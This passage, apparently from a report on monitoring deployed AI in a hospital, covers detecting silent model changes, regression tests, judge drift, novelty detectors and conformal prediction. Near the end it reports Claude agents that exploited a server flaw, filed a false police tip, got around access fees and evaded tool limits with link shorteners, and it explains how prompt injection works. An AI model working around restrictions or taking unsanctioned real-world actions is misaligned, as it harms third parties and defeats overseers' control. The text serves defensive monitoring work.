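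To compare methods, the researchers made 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding random noise. The accuracy column below gives the probability that a method scores an altered model higher than an unaltered one. The cost is for one year of hourly sampling at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
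| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The cost difference is more convincing than the accuracy difference, since the confidence intervals for the first two methods overlap. However, log probabilities were much better at detecting small changes. They reliably revealed the deletion of about one weight in 1,000, whereas the algebra questions worked reliably only when about one in 16 was deleted, and the longer replies only when half were. The low price also means some delay, because collecting ten new samples takes ten hours at one request an hour.

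The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints (each one model served by one provider) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might have expected to be stable because anyone can download the weights.

These changes are only suspected, because no provider confirmed any of them. Of the companies the researchers contacted, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, although one of those said it makes changes regularly. The alarm rule could also have missed many subtler changes, because it required S both to be far above its usual level for that endpoint and to exceed 1, which means that the tokens' probabilities had typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. That may help explain why the researchers found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints, although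 Ristea and Mavroudis found that OpenAI's fingerprints were unstable.

An alarm from this method means only that the output probabilities have changed. The cause could be new weights, a new system prompt or a different graphics chip, and an alarm doesn't show whether patients would notice the change. One of the 37 alarms probably came from a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. The method can also miss a change that doesn't affect the first token, such as a new setting that makes long replies end sooner.

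### Newer methods that need only the text

Most endpoints don't return log probabilities, so several groups have developed methods that use only the reply. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues use border inputs, which are prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At temperature 0, most short prompts always get the same first token, but on border inputs rounding error makes the model alternate between the two. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, after which the model returns the same token every time.

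B3IT sends random short prompts three times each and keeps five that get mixed answers. It records 50 answers to each as a reference, then collects only three answers per prompt at each check. If a prompt has two equally likely output tokens, all three answers will match by chance a quarter of the time, so that result on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. All five prompts would give identical answers by chance in only about one in 1,000 checks.

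B3IT reached an accuracy of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, while the best rival that also used only text reached 0.88 for $67. In a field test, the researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, including Together AI's switch to a different Mistral model. The main obstacle is finding the near-ties. The researchers found them on 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a heavier method called Stability Monitor. Every few hours it collects 800 very short replies to a fixed set of prompts and converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then calculates an energy distance, which is twice the average distance between old and new replies, minus both the average distance among the old replies and the average distance among the new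 ones. The result is close to zero if the two sets come from the same distribution.

In controlled tests with hourly checks, Stability Monitor detected a new model family, a new version, new serving software and a switch to lower-precision weights at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a cut in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In live use, it raised an alarm in December 2025 about the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. It also found that one provider's Kimi K2 endpoint changed at nearly every check, while the developer's own endpoint stayed stable throughout. An alarm about the unstable provider carries almost no information, and the hospital would do better to choose another host.

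All these methods compare an endpoint with its own past. *KBF* (2026) points out that this works poorly with relays (companies that pass requests on to other providers), because relays change suppliers and settings too often to have a stable history. It also cites evidence that someone can fine-tune a cheap model to pass some tests that identify a model by its style. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a separate audit for the effort setting.

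### Measuring whether a change matters

To find out whether a change affects patients, the hospital needs a regression set, which might include descriptions of chest pain in different words and languages, requests to move an appointment, and attempts to get another patient's details. Zhou recommends covering core tasks and past failures, and rerunning the set after any change to the model, the prompt templates, the ranking of retrieved documents or the documents themselves. The test should fail on broken rules, such as a new factual error or a weaker refusal, but not on harmless differences in wording. Because a provider may change something without the hospital knowing, the hospital also needs to run the set on a schedule and whenever a change detector raises an alarm.

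Chishti and colleagues suggest grouping the tests by risk and giving each group its own pass mark. In their example of a programming assistant, database code must pass more than 95% of its tests, structured output must be valid every time, and there must be no security violations. An update that misses any of these marks goes to a person for review. Separate marks prevent a large gain in one group from hiding a loss in another.

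In a small trial of their own idea, they ran 25 prompts three to five times each on several Claude models. Database and login code stayed mostly stable, while structured output changed a lot between versions. One function passed all its tests one day and failed one of them the next, and they suspected a silent change to the servers. With so few runs, ordinary variation between answers is at least as likely an explanation.

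**Flip rates.** An average can improve while individual answers get worse. Suppose the old assistant handles 900 of 1,000 test messages correctly and the new one handles 920:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 |

The update is better by two percentage points, but it gets 40 answers wrong that used to be right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) calls these negative flips and defines the negative flip rate as the probability that the new version is wrong when the old one was right. The old version got 900 answers right, so the rate here is 40/900, or 4.4%. A doctor would want to read those 40 replies, since a new mistake about chest pain could outweigh 60 improvements in appointment requests.

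Sheng and Lu studied successive versions of small open-weight models and found negative flips, where an update turns a correct answer into a wrong one, even when average accuracy rose by up to 20 points. On a set of 500 short programming tasks, each update broke between 17 and 40 programs that the old version had written correctly. They also tried to predict which requests an update would break, so that the software could send the riskiest 10% back to the old model. No single warning sign worked for every task and update. In one of the three cases they highlight, sending requests back clearly raised overall accuracy, by 1.8 points. The approach also requires the old model to still be available.

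A flip rate can be high even when nothing has changed. If every message had an independent 90% chance of a correct reply, running the same assistant twice would give a negative flip rate of 10%. To account for this, evaluators can first run the old version against itself and use that rate as the baseline. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that Chen and colleagues ran a similar check in a later version of their study and found that the same model contradicted itself on 2.8% of answers in one case and 7.0% in another.

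*Beyond the Mean* (2026) borrows a rule from clinical psychology for judging whether performance on an individual question has changed. Testers ask each version the same question several times, divide the change in its success rate by the standard error of that change, and treat the change as real if the ratio exceeds 1.96. If a question goes from nine correct answers out of ten to six, the ratio is about 1.7, so the change could be chance. A fall from nine to five gives about 2.2, which exceeds the threshold. But in a set of 1,000 questions, around 50 would pass the threshold by chance, so a person still has to read the flagged answers.

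**Flips in what the system does.** Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simpler measure that doesn't require anyone to mark the answers:

D = share of requests x for which g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)

Here g(x) is the type of outcome, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or taking an action. If the assistant used to send messages about chest pain to a nurse and now answers them itself, D rises, even if the new answers are good. But D stays the same if the assistant still answers and now gets the dose wrong, so Abbas and colleagues recommend using D alongside a check of correctness.

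**Reasoning can hide a change.** Kaplan fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, then tested whether the model would seek more power or resources than its task required. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour looked normal even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. The result comes from one small, deliberately altered model, but it suggests that a vendor who lowers a product's adjustable effort setting to save money could expose a problem introduced by an earlier update. Kaplan recommends testing safety with reasoning both on and off.

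### Staged release, rollback and user reports

A staged release gives a new version to a small share of users first, then to more if nothing goes wrong. This limits the number of people a bad update can harm, but rare failures take longer to appear in a small group. With 5 million messages a year, a 1% stage handles about 137 a day. If the new version mishandles 0.3% of messages, the hospital would need about 1,000 messages, or just over a week, for a 95% chance of at least one failure, and someone would still have to recognise it.

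The incidents show that releasing a change to a small group first does not guarantee that problems will be caught. Anthropic normally releases this way, and OpenAI's test group preferred the sycophantic model. After the Claude Code problems, Anthropic promised that any change that might make the model less capable would get a gradual rollout, a wider set of tests and a "soak period", in which the change runs for a while before wider release. OpenAI said that poor behaviour could block a launch even when the A/B results look good, and that it would sometimes add an early trial for volunteers.

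Rolling back to the previous version is the fastest remedy when nobody yet knows the cause, but it works only if that version is still available. The hospital can keep old copies of its own prompt and documents, but it can return to an old model only while the provider still offers it. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* criticized OpenAI in 2023 for keeping its snapshots for only a few months. A hospital that may need to switch quickly should therefore test a second model in advance. Rollback also can't cancel a wrong booking or retract advice that a patient has already followed, so the hospital needs a record of which version sent each reply.

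User reports were important in all three incidents, and Anthropic says they helped it isolate the bugs. But report counts are noisy. If the hospital normally gets 20 complaints a week, chance alone moves the count up or down by four or five, so a rise to 25 would not stand out. A CUSUM chart, like the one described for the sepsis score, would reveal a lasting rise sooner. Anthropic also had trouble connecting complaints to particular changes, which is easier if each report automatically records the time, the versions and the server.

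Patients will report a missing appointment or Thai characters in an English reply, but they are much less likely to report reassuring advice that is wrong. To catch such errors, the hospital needs clinicians to review a sample of replies, including ones that patients liked.

### When the judge changes

Clinicians can't read 5 million replies a year, so many organisations use a second language model as a judge. It scores each reply against written criteria, and the team investigates if the average score falls. But the judge can also change without notice, and then the average may fall even though the replies are as good as before.

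*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates changes in the judge from changes in the assistant it scores by using an anchor set, a fixed collection of replies that people have already scored. The current judge rescores these replies at regular intervals, mixed in with its normal work. Since the anchor replies never change, a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones must come from the judge. If only the scores on its normal work fall, the assistant is the likely cause.

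Li also shows that a common way of watching for such shifts doesn't work. The method runs a standard significance test at the 5% level every time a new score arrives, so false alarms accumulate. In Li's experiments, it raised an alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and stakes part of it on each new score, winning if the judge seems to have changed. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money grows twentyfold is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs. The team can therefore check the monitor after every score without causing extra false alarms.

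In a test on existing data, Li replaced one version of Google's Gemini with another as the judge. The monitor detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the assistant. A stricter scoring prompt was harder to identify because it also lowered the main scores, but the monitor still correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. If both alarms go off close together, the rule always attributes the change to the judge. This is sensible because a changed judge makes the main alarm unreliable, but the assistant may have got worse at the same time. The team would have to rescore recent replies with a judge it trusts before ruling that out.

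Even a planned upgrade can make a model unreliable as a judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30% changed. It still wrote a sensible, specific comment on each proposal, so someone who read only the comments would not have noticed the change in scoring.

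These faults need different remedies. If the new judge is just stricter or more lenient, the team can adjust its scores. If it ranks replies differently, no adjustment will recover the old ranking, and the team has to rescore the old replies with the new judge. If it gives nearly everything the same score, the team shouldn't use it for that task. Zhang and Yang propose checking for all three faults with about 200 calls on examples of known quality before switching judges.

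A newer or larger judge isn't reliably better, either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax. Zhang and Yang report that only the step from the smallest Qwen model to the next size up robustly improved accuracy. Results also vary by task. The Mistral judge that failed on research proposals could still tell good work from bad on code reviews, although it was much more lenient than its predecessor. The hospital therefore can't rely on someone else's test of a judge, and its anchor set has to consist of replies to patients, scored by its own clinicians.

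## Inputs unlike those the system was trained or tested on

A regression set contains only the requests that somebody thought to put in it. Eventually the hospital's systems will receive others, such as the chart of a patient with a condition missing from the training records, or a parent's question about a drug that came out last week. Drift monitors are little help with these, because they compare whole populations of inputs, and one unusual input hardly changes a monthly average. The hospital needs to recognise each novel input individually, preferably before anyone acts on the output.

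Researchers usually call such inputs out-of-distribution (OOD). The term covers more than novel inputs. In their 2025 review, Naveed and colleagues also apply it to corrupted readings, drifted data and inputs crafted by an attacker.

### Confident answers about unfamiliar patients

A predictive model has a fixed list of possible answers and returns one of them whatever the input. Take a sepsis score with a single input:

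risk = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here x measures how abnormal a patient's readings are, and every patient in the training data had a value between −4 and 4. The formula gives a patient at 2 a risk of 88% and a patient at 20, far outside that range, a risk of 99.9999998%. The 20 could be a typing error, a reading in the wrong unit, or a rare disease unrelated to infection. The formula extends the curve that fitted ordinary patients, so the answer looks more certain the further out the input lies.

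With decision trees, which the second version of Epic's score uses, confidence stops growing as patients get further from the training data, but it doesn't fall. A tree splits patients at values within the range of the training data, so everyone beyond the outermost split gets the same answer. If patients above 3 get a risk of 95%, so does a patient at 20.

Models that choose among several answers have the same problem. The softmax function divides 100% of the probability among the listed answers and leaves nothing for "none of these". A model that sorts chest X-rays into pneumonia, fluid and healthy will assign an X-ray of a foot to one of those three categories.

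### Four detectors and one strange patient

A novelty detector scores each input and flags it if the score is beyond a threshold, which developers set using familiar cases. Most of the dozens of published designs build on one of four ideas.

The simplest detection method uses the highest class probability, max P(i). If the model's best answer has a probability of only 40%, the input may be unfamiliar. But softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so it discards any information in their overall size. Scores of 10, 8 and 7 give the top answer 84%, and so do scores of 2, 0 and −1.

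The energy score keeps that information:

E(x) = −ln(Σᵢ e^zᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the score for answer i. The energy is −10.2 for the high scores and −2.2 for the low ones. Familiar inputs tend to produce high scores and therefore low energy, so a detector would flag the second input. The weakness is that ordinary training does little to constrain the overall size of the scores. It usually rewards the model only for its probabilities, and adding 5 to every score would leave those unchanged.

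A third kind of detector ignores the answer and measures distance from the training data. It can use the distance to the nearest training examples, or the Mahalanobis distance from their average:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

In this formula, μ is the average training input, and the matrix Σ contains the variance of each input and the covariance of each pair. With one input, d is the number of standard deviations from the average. With several, d can also be large because the combination of values is unusual. Suppose two readings have a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. A patient two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 2.1. If one reading is two above and the other two below, the distance is 8.9, although neither reading is unusual by itself.

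For images, developers usually measure distance between a neural network's internal features, since raw pixels are a poor measure of content. If the network has been trained in a way that makes its features insensitive to whatever makes an image unfamiliar, that image's features will be close to those of familiar images. With hundreds of features, distances between pairs of inputs also tend to become similar, which makes outliers harder to detect.

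The last idea is to train several models and measure how much they disagree:

V(x) = (1/M) Σₘ (pₘ − p̄)²

M is the number of models, pₘ is the risk that model m gives, and p̄ is the average. If five models give a patient risks of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the average is 50% and the standard deviation (the square root of V) is 28 points. If all five give 50%, the average is still 50% but the standard deviation is zero, and the patient is probably an ordinary borderline case. D3M, the drift monitor described earlier, applies a related idea to groups of patients. A weakness of comparing models this way is that models of the same type, trained on the same data, may extrapolate in the same way.

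The patient at 20 shows how much these weaknesses matter. The table's figures are based on assumed training values with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The energy is calculated from a score of x for "sepsis" and 0 for "no sepsis". The ensemble is five versions of the formula, which multiply x by 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1.1 and 1.2.

| Detector | Patient at 2 | Patient at 20 | Which looks more novel? |
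|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 88% | 99.9999998% | The patient at 2 |
| Energy | −2.1 | −20 | The patient at 2 |
| Distance | 1.3 | 13.3 | The patient at 20 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 3 points | Almost 0 | The patient at 2 |

Three of the four detectors rate the unfamiliar input as more familiar than ordinary ones. A one-input logistic score is an unusually hard case for them, because its output can only become more extreme as the input does. Unfamiliar images often match none of the patterns an image network has learned, so their scores are low and the energy detector works better. For a score based on chart entries, though, the hospital should start with the distance detector and an even simpler check that each reading lies within the range of the training data.

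### Plainly foreign and nearly familiar inputs

*A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) describes how OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, divides its test images into near-OOD images, which resemble the training categories in meaning or appearance, and far-OOD images, which differ much more. For a model that recognises dog breeds, a picture of a wolf would be near-OOD and a picture of a brick wall would be far-OOD.

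The usual measure of a detector is how many foreign inputs it misses when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares 12 detectors this way on a network trained to recognise the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. These are averages over two near sets and three far ones:

| Detector | Near images missed | Far images missed |
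|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 71% | 49% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 73% | 37% |
| VNS, the paper's own method | 56% | 28% |
| ASH | 95% | 95% |

VNS has the lowest overall miss rate of the 12 detectors, but it misses more than half of the near images, and 70% of those in the harder near set. Distance does better than the highest class probability on far images but not on near ones. ASH, a published detector, does no better here than accepting 95% of all images at random, so even a detector with a good reputation needs to be tested on the model it will protect.

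*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses a different kind of network, one that links images with text, and finds a similar gap. With ImageNet as the familiar data, its detector misses 18% of the images in a far set of textures and 61% of those in a near set called NINCO. In another test, where the familiar data are small photographs in ten categories, the detector catches every handwritten digit but misses 37% of small photographs from 100 other categories.

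On NINCO, the detector ranks a random foreign image as more novel than a random familiar one 84% of the time, but at the usual threshold it misses 61% of the foreign images. A hospital choosing a detector should ask for the miss rate at a threshold it would find acceptable.

Published comparisons probably overstate detectors' performance in other ways too. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) compares its method with 22 earlier ones, but takes the earlier results from their own papers and a public leaderboard. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) notes that researchers developed and tuned most detectors on natural images. It therefore retunes them for each benchmark, using validation sets that include foreign examples where the benchmark provides them. A hospital can collect some foreign examples,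 such as children's charts for a score designed for adults, but it will have no examples of the kinds of input it didn't anticipate.

Unfamiliar text also varies in how far it is from the training data. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026), which presents a tool for building text classifiers, tests them on four grades of unfamiliar message. The closest come from unseen classes within a familiar category, followed by messages from other categories in the same dataset, messages from a different field, and computer-generated gibberish. The test includes equal numbers from each available grade, so an average can be misleading. For example, a detector that catches 40%, 80%, 95% and 100% of the four grades averages 79%, but it would catch little more than 40% in real use if nearly all the unfamiliar messages were of the closest kind.

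Novel inputs are also rare, so most alarms are false. Suppose 10 of 10,000 patients are novel, and the detector catches 58% of them while flagging 5% of the others. It would raise about six true flags and 500 false ones, and staff would soon ignore it. A stricter threshold reduces the false flags but misses more of the novel patients, usually starting with those most similar to the training data.

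### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, rather than a single answer. It works with almost any predictive model and needs only some extra cases with known outcomes, called calibration cases.

A hospital might use a model to decide whether a patient in the emergency department should go home, to a ward or to intensive care. The hospital wants the model to give a set of possible destinations that includes the right one at least 90% of the time, and has 99 patients' records for calibration.

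1. For each calibration patient, it calculates s = 1 − P(correct answer). A high s means that the model gave the correct answer a low probability.
2. It sorts the 99 values and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.7. In general, for n cases and an allowed error rate α, it takes the value at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new patient, the set contains every answer for which 1 − P is at most 0.7, which means every answer with a probability of at least 30%.

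A patient with probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2% gets the set {home}. One with 60%, 35% and 5% gets {home, ward}, and a doctor has to choose.

If the new patient comes from the same source as the 99, their s is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case the set includes the correct answer. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor or its probabilities are uncalibrated, but a poor model produces larger sets.

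The argument does require the new patient and the calibration patients to be exchangeable, like cards in a shuffled pack. A novel patient breaks this assumption. If all 99 calibration patients were adults, there is no reason to expect a child's s to be equally likely in every place, so nobody can say how often the set will be right. If the child needs a transfer to a children's hospital, which isn't on the list, the set will always be wrong.

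The size of the set isn't a reliable sign of an unfamiliar input either. For the one-input sepsis score, the method would normally give the patient at 20 a set containing only "sepsis", the same set it gives a clear-cut familiar case.

Even without novel inputs, the 90% is an average over all patients. If children are 5% of patients, the sets could be right for 92.1% of adults and 50% of children and still be right for 90% overall. The hospital can calibrate separately for each group it knows about, if it has enough cases, but not for a group nobody has thought of.

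The same ranking argument can give a novelty detector a reliable false-alarm rate. The hospital calculates the distance from the training data for 999 familiar patients that the detector hasn't used before. If the detector flags only patients who are farther away than all 999, a new familiar patient has a one in 1,000 chance of being flagged. This rate holds as long as familiar patients stay the same, but it doesn't measure how many novel patients the detector will catch.

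### What "novel" means for a generative model

The hospital can't compare messages sent to the patient assistant with the assistant's training data, because that data is vast and the developer hasn't disclosed most of it. The closest workable definition of a novel input is a message unlike any the hospital has tested. Software can convert each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measure its distance from the closest message in the regression set.

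A question can be new to the hospital's tests without being new to the assistant. For example, a question about a common antibiotic may be absent from the tests but appear thousands of times in the training data, so the assistant may answer it correctly. A large distance from the test questions means that the hospital has no evidence about the answer's quality, not that the answer is likely to be wrong.

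The two systems also fail differently. The sepsis score returns a number even when its input makes no sense, while the assistant can ask a question, decline, take an action nobody foresaw, or invent an answer that can be as fluent as a correct one.

### Semantic entropy

One way to detect invented answers is to ask the same question several times and see whether the meaning changes. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues used a measure called semantic entropy to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. The software samples, say, ten answers, and another model judges which of them mean the same thing. If a share p_c of the answers falls in group c, then

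H = −Σ p_c ln(p_c)

Suppose a patient asks how long to wait between two doses. Seven answers say six hours, two say four and one says twelve. The entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The entropy is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It is 0 if all ten answers agree and 2.30 if all ten differ.

The measure is useful because it groups answers by meaning. "Wait six hours" and "leave a six-hour gap" use different words, and a program that compared only the words could report an entropy of 2.30 for ten answers that all agree. But the judging model can make mistakes, and putting "5 mg" and "50 mg" in one group would hide the disagreement that matters most.

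High entropy isn't always a sign of error. Ten answers to "How can I sleep better?" may all differ and still be sensible. The measure suits questions with one short correct answer, such as a dose, a date or a name. Long replies must first be split into separate claims, and each claim tested with its own question.

The measure's main weakness is that it misses errors the model repeats. If an outdated leaflet in the hospital's document store gives the wrong interval, the assistant may copy it ten times out of ten, which gives an entropy of 0. In Riasat's gene-list experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 repeated the same wrong list in all ten runs. The measure also needs random sampling, because most disagreement disappears at temperature 0.

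Asking several models the same question is a partial remedy. The three models in Riasat's experiment gave different lists, so comparing them would have exposed a problem, though it would not have shown which model was right. Models that learned the same common mistake, or used the same outdated leaflet, would still give the same wrong answer.

If the model gives a dangerous answer 10% of the time, ten samples will include no dangerous answer in 35% of cases (0.9¹⁰). Sampling ten answers to each of 5 million messages a year also means generating 50 million answers and comparing them, so it makes more sense to reserve the test for messages where a wrong fact could do harm.

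Abbas and colleagues (2026) cite semantic entropy as a way to find confabulations that fluent wording hides. Their system combines such estimates of uncertainty with the consequences of being wrong, whether the request needs current evidence, and whether an action would be irreversible. An assistant that is 95% sure can then answer a question about parking but withhold an answer about insulin.

### Unintended actions on real websites

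An agent can take unexpected actions in unforeseen situations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude. The model exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-reading tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

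In the best-documented case, reported in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, saying that it might have information about a case. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

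*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that no alarm went off during the incidents and that Anthropic found most of them in a review of transcripts that began in July. Anthropic looked first at cybersecurity tests, in which internet access was supposed to be off, and later at other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It searched for severe incidents before milder ones, which is sensible but helps explain why a false police tip could go unnoticed for weeks.

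Novelty explains the police tip better than it explains the other failures, but at most in part. Choosing pages at random guarantees that an agent will meet some that nobody has considered, and no tester seems to have asked what it should do with a form for murder witnesses. But web forms are not new to language models, and the purpose of this one was clear from the page. The agent had no rule against submitting invented information to strangers, and no software would have stopped it from doing so.

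The other cases seem to depend even less on novel inputs. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. This can happen on a familiar website as easily as on an unfamiliar one. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on the Korean forum PyTorchKR, says the cases described in detail arose in ordinary work such as web searches, scientific analysis and form filling. It also reports that Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of them, although real users give vague instructions every day.

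A detector that checked only inputs would therefore probably have missed most of these cases. A check on actions is more likely to catch them, because it doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing the webpage. The hospital's assistant needs to book and change appointments, so the software around it can refuse every other action and hold any form addressed to an outside website until a person approves it.

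Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked, and said it was changing its training. Rijo reports that, according to the company, its new tooling blocked every case in the report. This test is necessary, but blocking known cases is weak evidence that the tooling will block unforeseen ones. The report also omits the number of incidents and the number of transcripts reviewed, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often such actions occur.

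### Declining to answer and passing cases to a person

When a detector flags an input, the system can abstain (give no answer) or escalate the case to a person. If the sepsis score abstains and the chart shows a blank, a busy nurse may read it as "no alert". The display should state that the score can't assess this patient, and the ward needs another way to spot sepsis, such as regular checks by a nurse.

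Abstention lowers the error rate among the remaining answers, but the system answers fewer cases. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies from the assistant would be wrong. The hospital sends the 200 most uncertain messages to staff, and these include 35 of the 50. Of the 800 replies the assistant still sends, 15 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 5% to 1.9%. If the uncertainty measure were no better than chance, the 200 messages would include only about ten of the errors, and the rate would stay at about 5%. Plotting the error rate against the share of messages answered, for every possible threshold, shows how well the measure identifies likely errors.

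The best threshold depends on costs. If a review costs $5 and a wrong reply about an appointment costs $50 in wasted time, and the reviewer is always right, escalation pays whenever the chance of an error is above 10%. Abbas and colleagues generalise this by adding up the costs of computation, retries, human review and expected failures:

C = C_infer + C_retry + C_review + Σₖ pₖLₖ

Here pₖ is the probability of failure type k and Lₖ is the damage it does. Lₖ excludes severe harms, such as a dangerous clinical error or the disclosure of sensitive data, because there is no defensible way to price them. Each severe harm has a maximum permitted probability instead, and a system that exceeds it is unacceptable however much money it saves.

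They also warn against judging systems by value per dollar, which rewards systems that do very little at low cost. In their example, each correct answer is worth $1. One system completes 20% of requests at a cost of $0.01 per request, and another completes 90% at $0.10. The first delivers $20 of value per dollar spent and the second only $9. But after subtracting costs, the first is worth $0.19 per request and the second $0.80. An assistant that escalates nearly everything could look excellent if judged by value per dollar.

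How readily a system should abstain depends on its use. Abbas and colleagues argue that little is lost when a research assistant declines to answer, because its user can rephrase the question or open the source. For an assistant in a clinic, they recommend a narrow scope, frequent abstention and escalation to a clinician. For high-volume customer support, they separate drafting from the authority to act, so a model might write an explanation of a refund but need a separate check before issuing the refund.

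They also want escalation to remain possible after the model has written its answer. A question that looks easy can turn out to be hard when the document search fails or two sources conflict, and a decision based only on the incoming message would miss this.

Some messages should go to a person however confident the model seems. A rule that sends every mention of chest pain to a nurse also catches the confident, consistent errors that semantic entropy misses. The rule still depends on recognising the topic, so it may miss a patient who calls the pain heartburn.

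Staff time limits how many messages the assistant can escalate. If it escalated 20% of 5 million messages a year and each took two minutes, staff would spend about 33,000 hours on them, or roughly 20 full-time jobs. An overloaded queue would delay replies, which could harm a patient with chest pain. Abbas and colleagues point out a similar danger when computing capacity runs short. A system near its capacity may shorten the context it reads or switch off a verifier, which would remove safeguards when demand was highest. The hospital should therefore track the length of the queue and the share of messages that each check covered.

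### Grouping messages to find new uses

Detectors look at one message at a time. To find out whether patients have started using the assistant for something new, the hospital can group its traffic by topic. Software puts messages with similar meanings together. A person or a language model then reads a sample from each group and gives it a name. The useful step is to set these groups beside the regression set, as in this imaginary month:

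| Topic | Share last month | Share this month | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments | 49% | 48% | 400 |
| Prescriptions | 23% | 22% | 250 |
| Test results | 17% | 17% | 200 |
| Bills | 11% | 12.6% | 150 |
| Photographs of skin problems | 0% | 0.4% | 0 |

At 5 million messages a year, the last row amounts to about 385 messages a week that ask for something close to a diagnosis, and the hospital has never tested how the assistant handles them. The hospital may have received no complaints about the replies, and the overall quality score would barely change even if half of them were bad.

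Grouping messages can reveal a new use only if the sample includes enough examples to form a visible group. If a use makes up 0.4% of traffic, a random sample of 750 messages has a 95% chance of containing at least one example, but one is too few to form a group. A 95% chance of at least ten examples requires a sample of about 4,000 messages.

The method's settings also affect what it finds. Some programs put every message into the nearest group, which can hide a new use inside an old group, as when skin photographs are filed under "test results". Others leave unusual messages ungrouped, and a reviewer should read some of these because a single dangerous request will never form a group. Groups can also change between runs even when the traffic has not. It is safer to keep the old groups fixed, count how many new messages fit them poorly, and look for new groups among those messages.

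Patients' messages are confidential, so the hospital may want software to remove names before grouping the messages, and to show most staff only the group labels and counts. Someone with permission still has to read examples, because a label such as "medication questions" could cover both messages about pharmacy opening hours and messages about an overdose.

A new group of messages is evidence of a new use, and the hospital must then check whether the assistant handles it well. Clinicians can score a sample of the replies while the software sends further messages of that kind to staff. If the replies are good enough, the hospital adds examples to the regression set and lets the assistant answer. If not, the hospital can keep sending skin photographs to a nurse and tell patients so before they upload one.

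## Prompt injection: how it works, how often it succeeds and what monitoring catches

A prompt injection is deliberate, unlike an innocent message that happens to confuse the patient assistant. An attacker can keep rewording the planted instructions until a version works, and one success may be enough.

### Why the attack is possible

Before the assistant replies to a patient, its software assembles a prompt from the hospital's instructions, the patient's message, parts of the chart, any attached documents and the results of any tools the assistant has already used. The model receives the prompt as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give some parts more authority than others. But the markers are also tokens, and nothing outside the model enforces them.

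In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre compares the attack with SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a web form. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation, because they use all of their input in the same way, to predict the next token.

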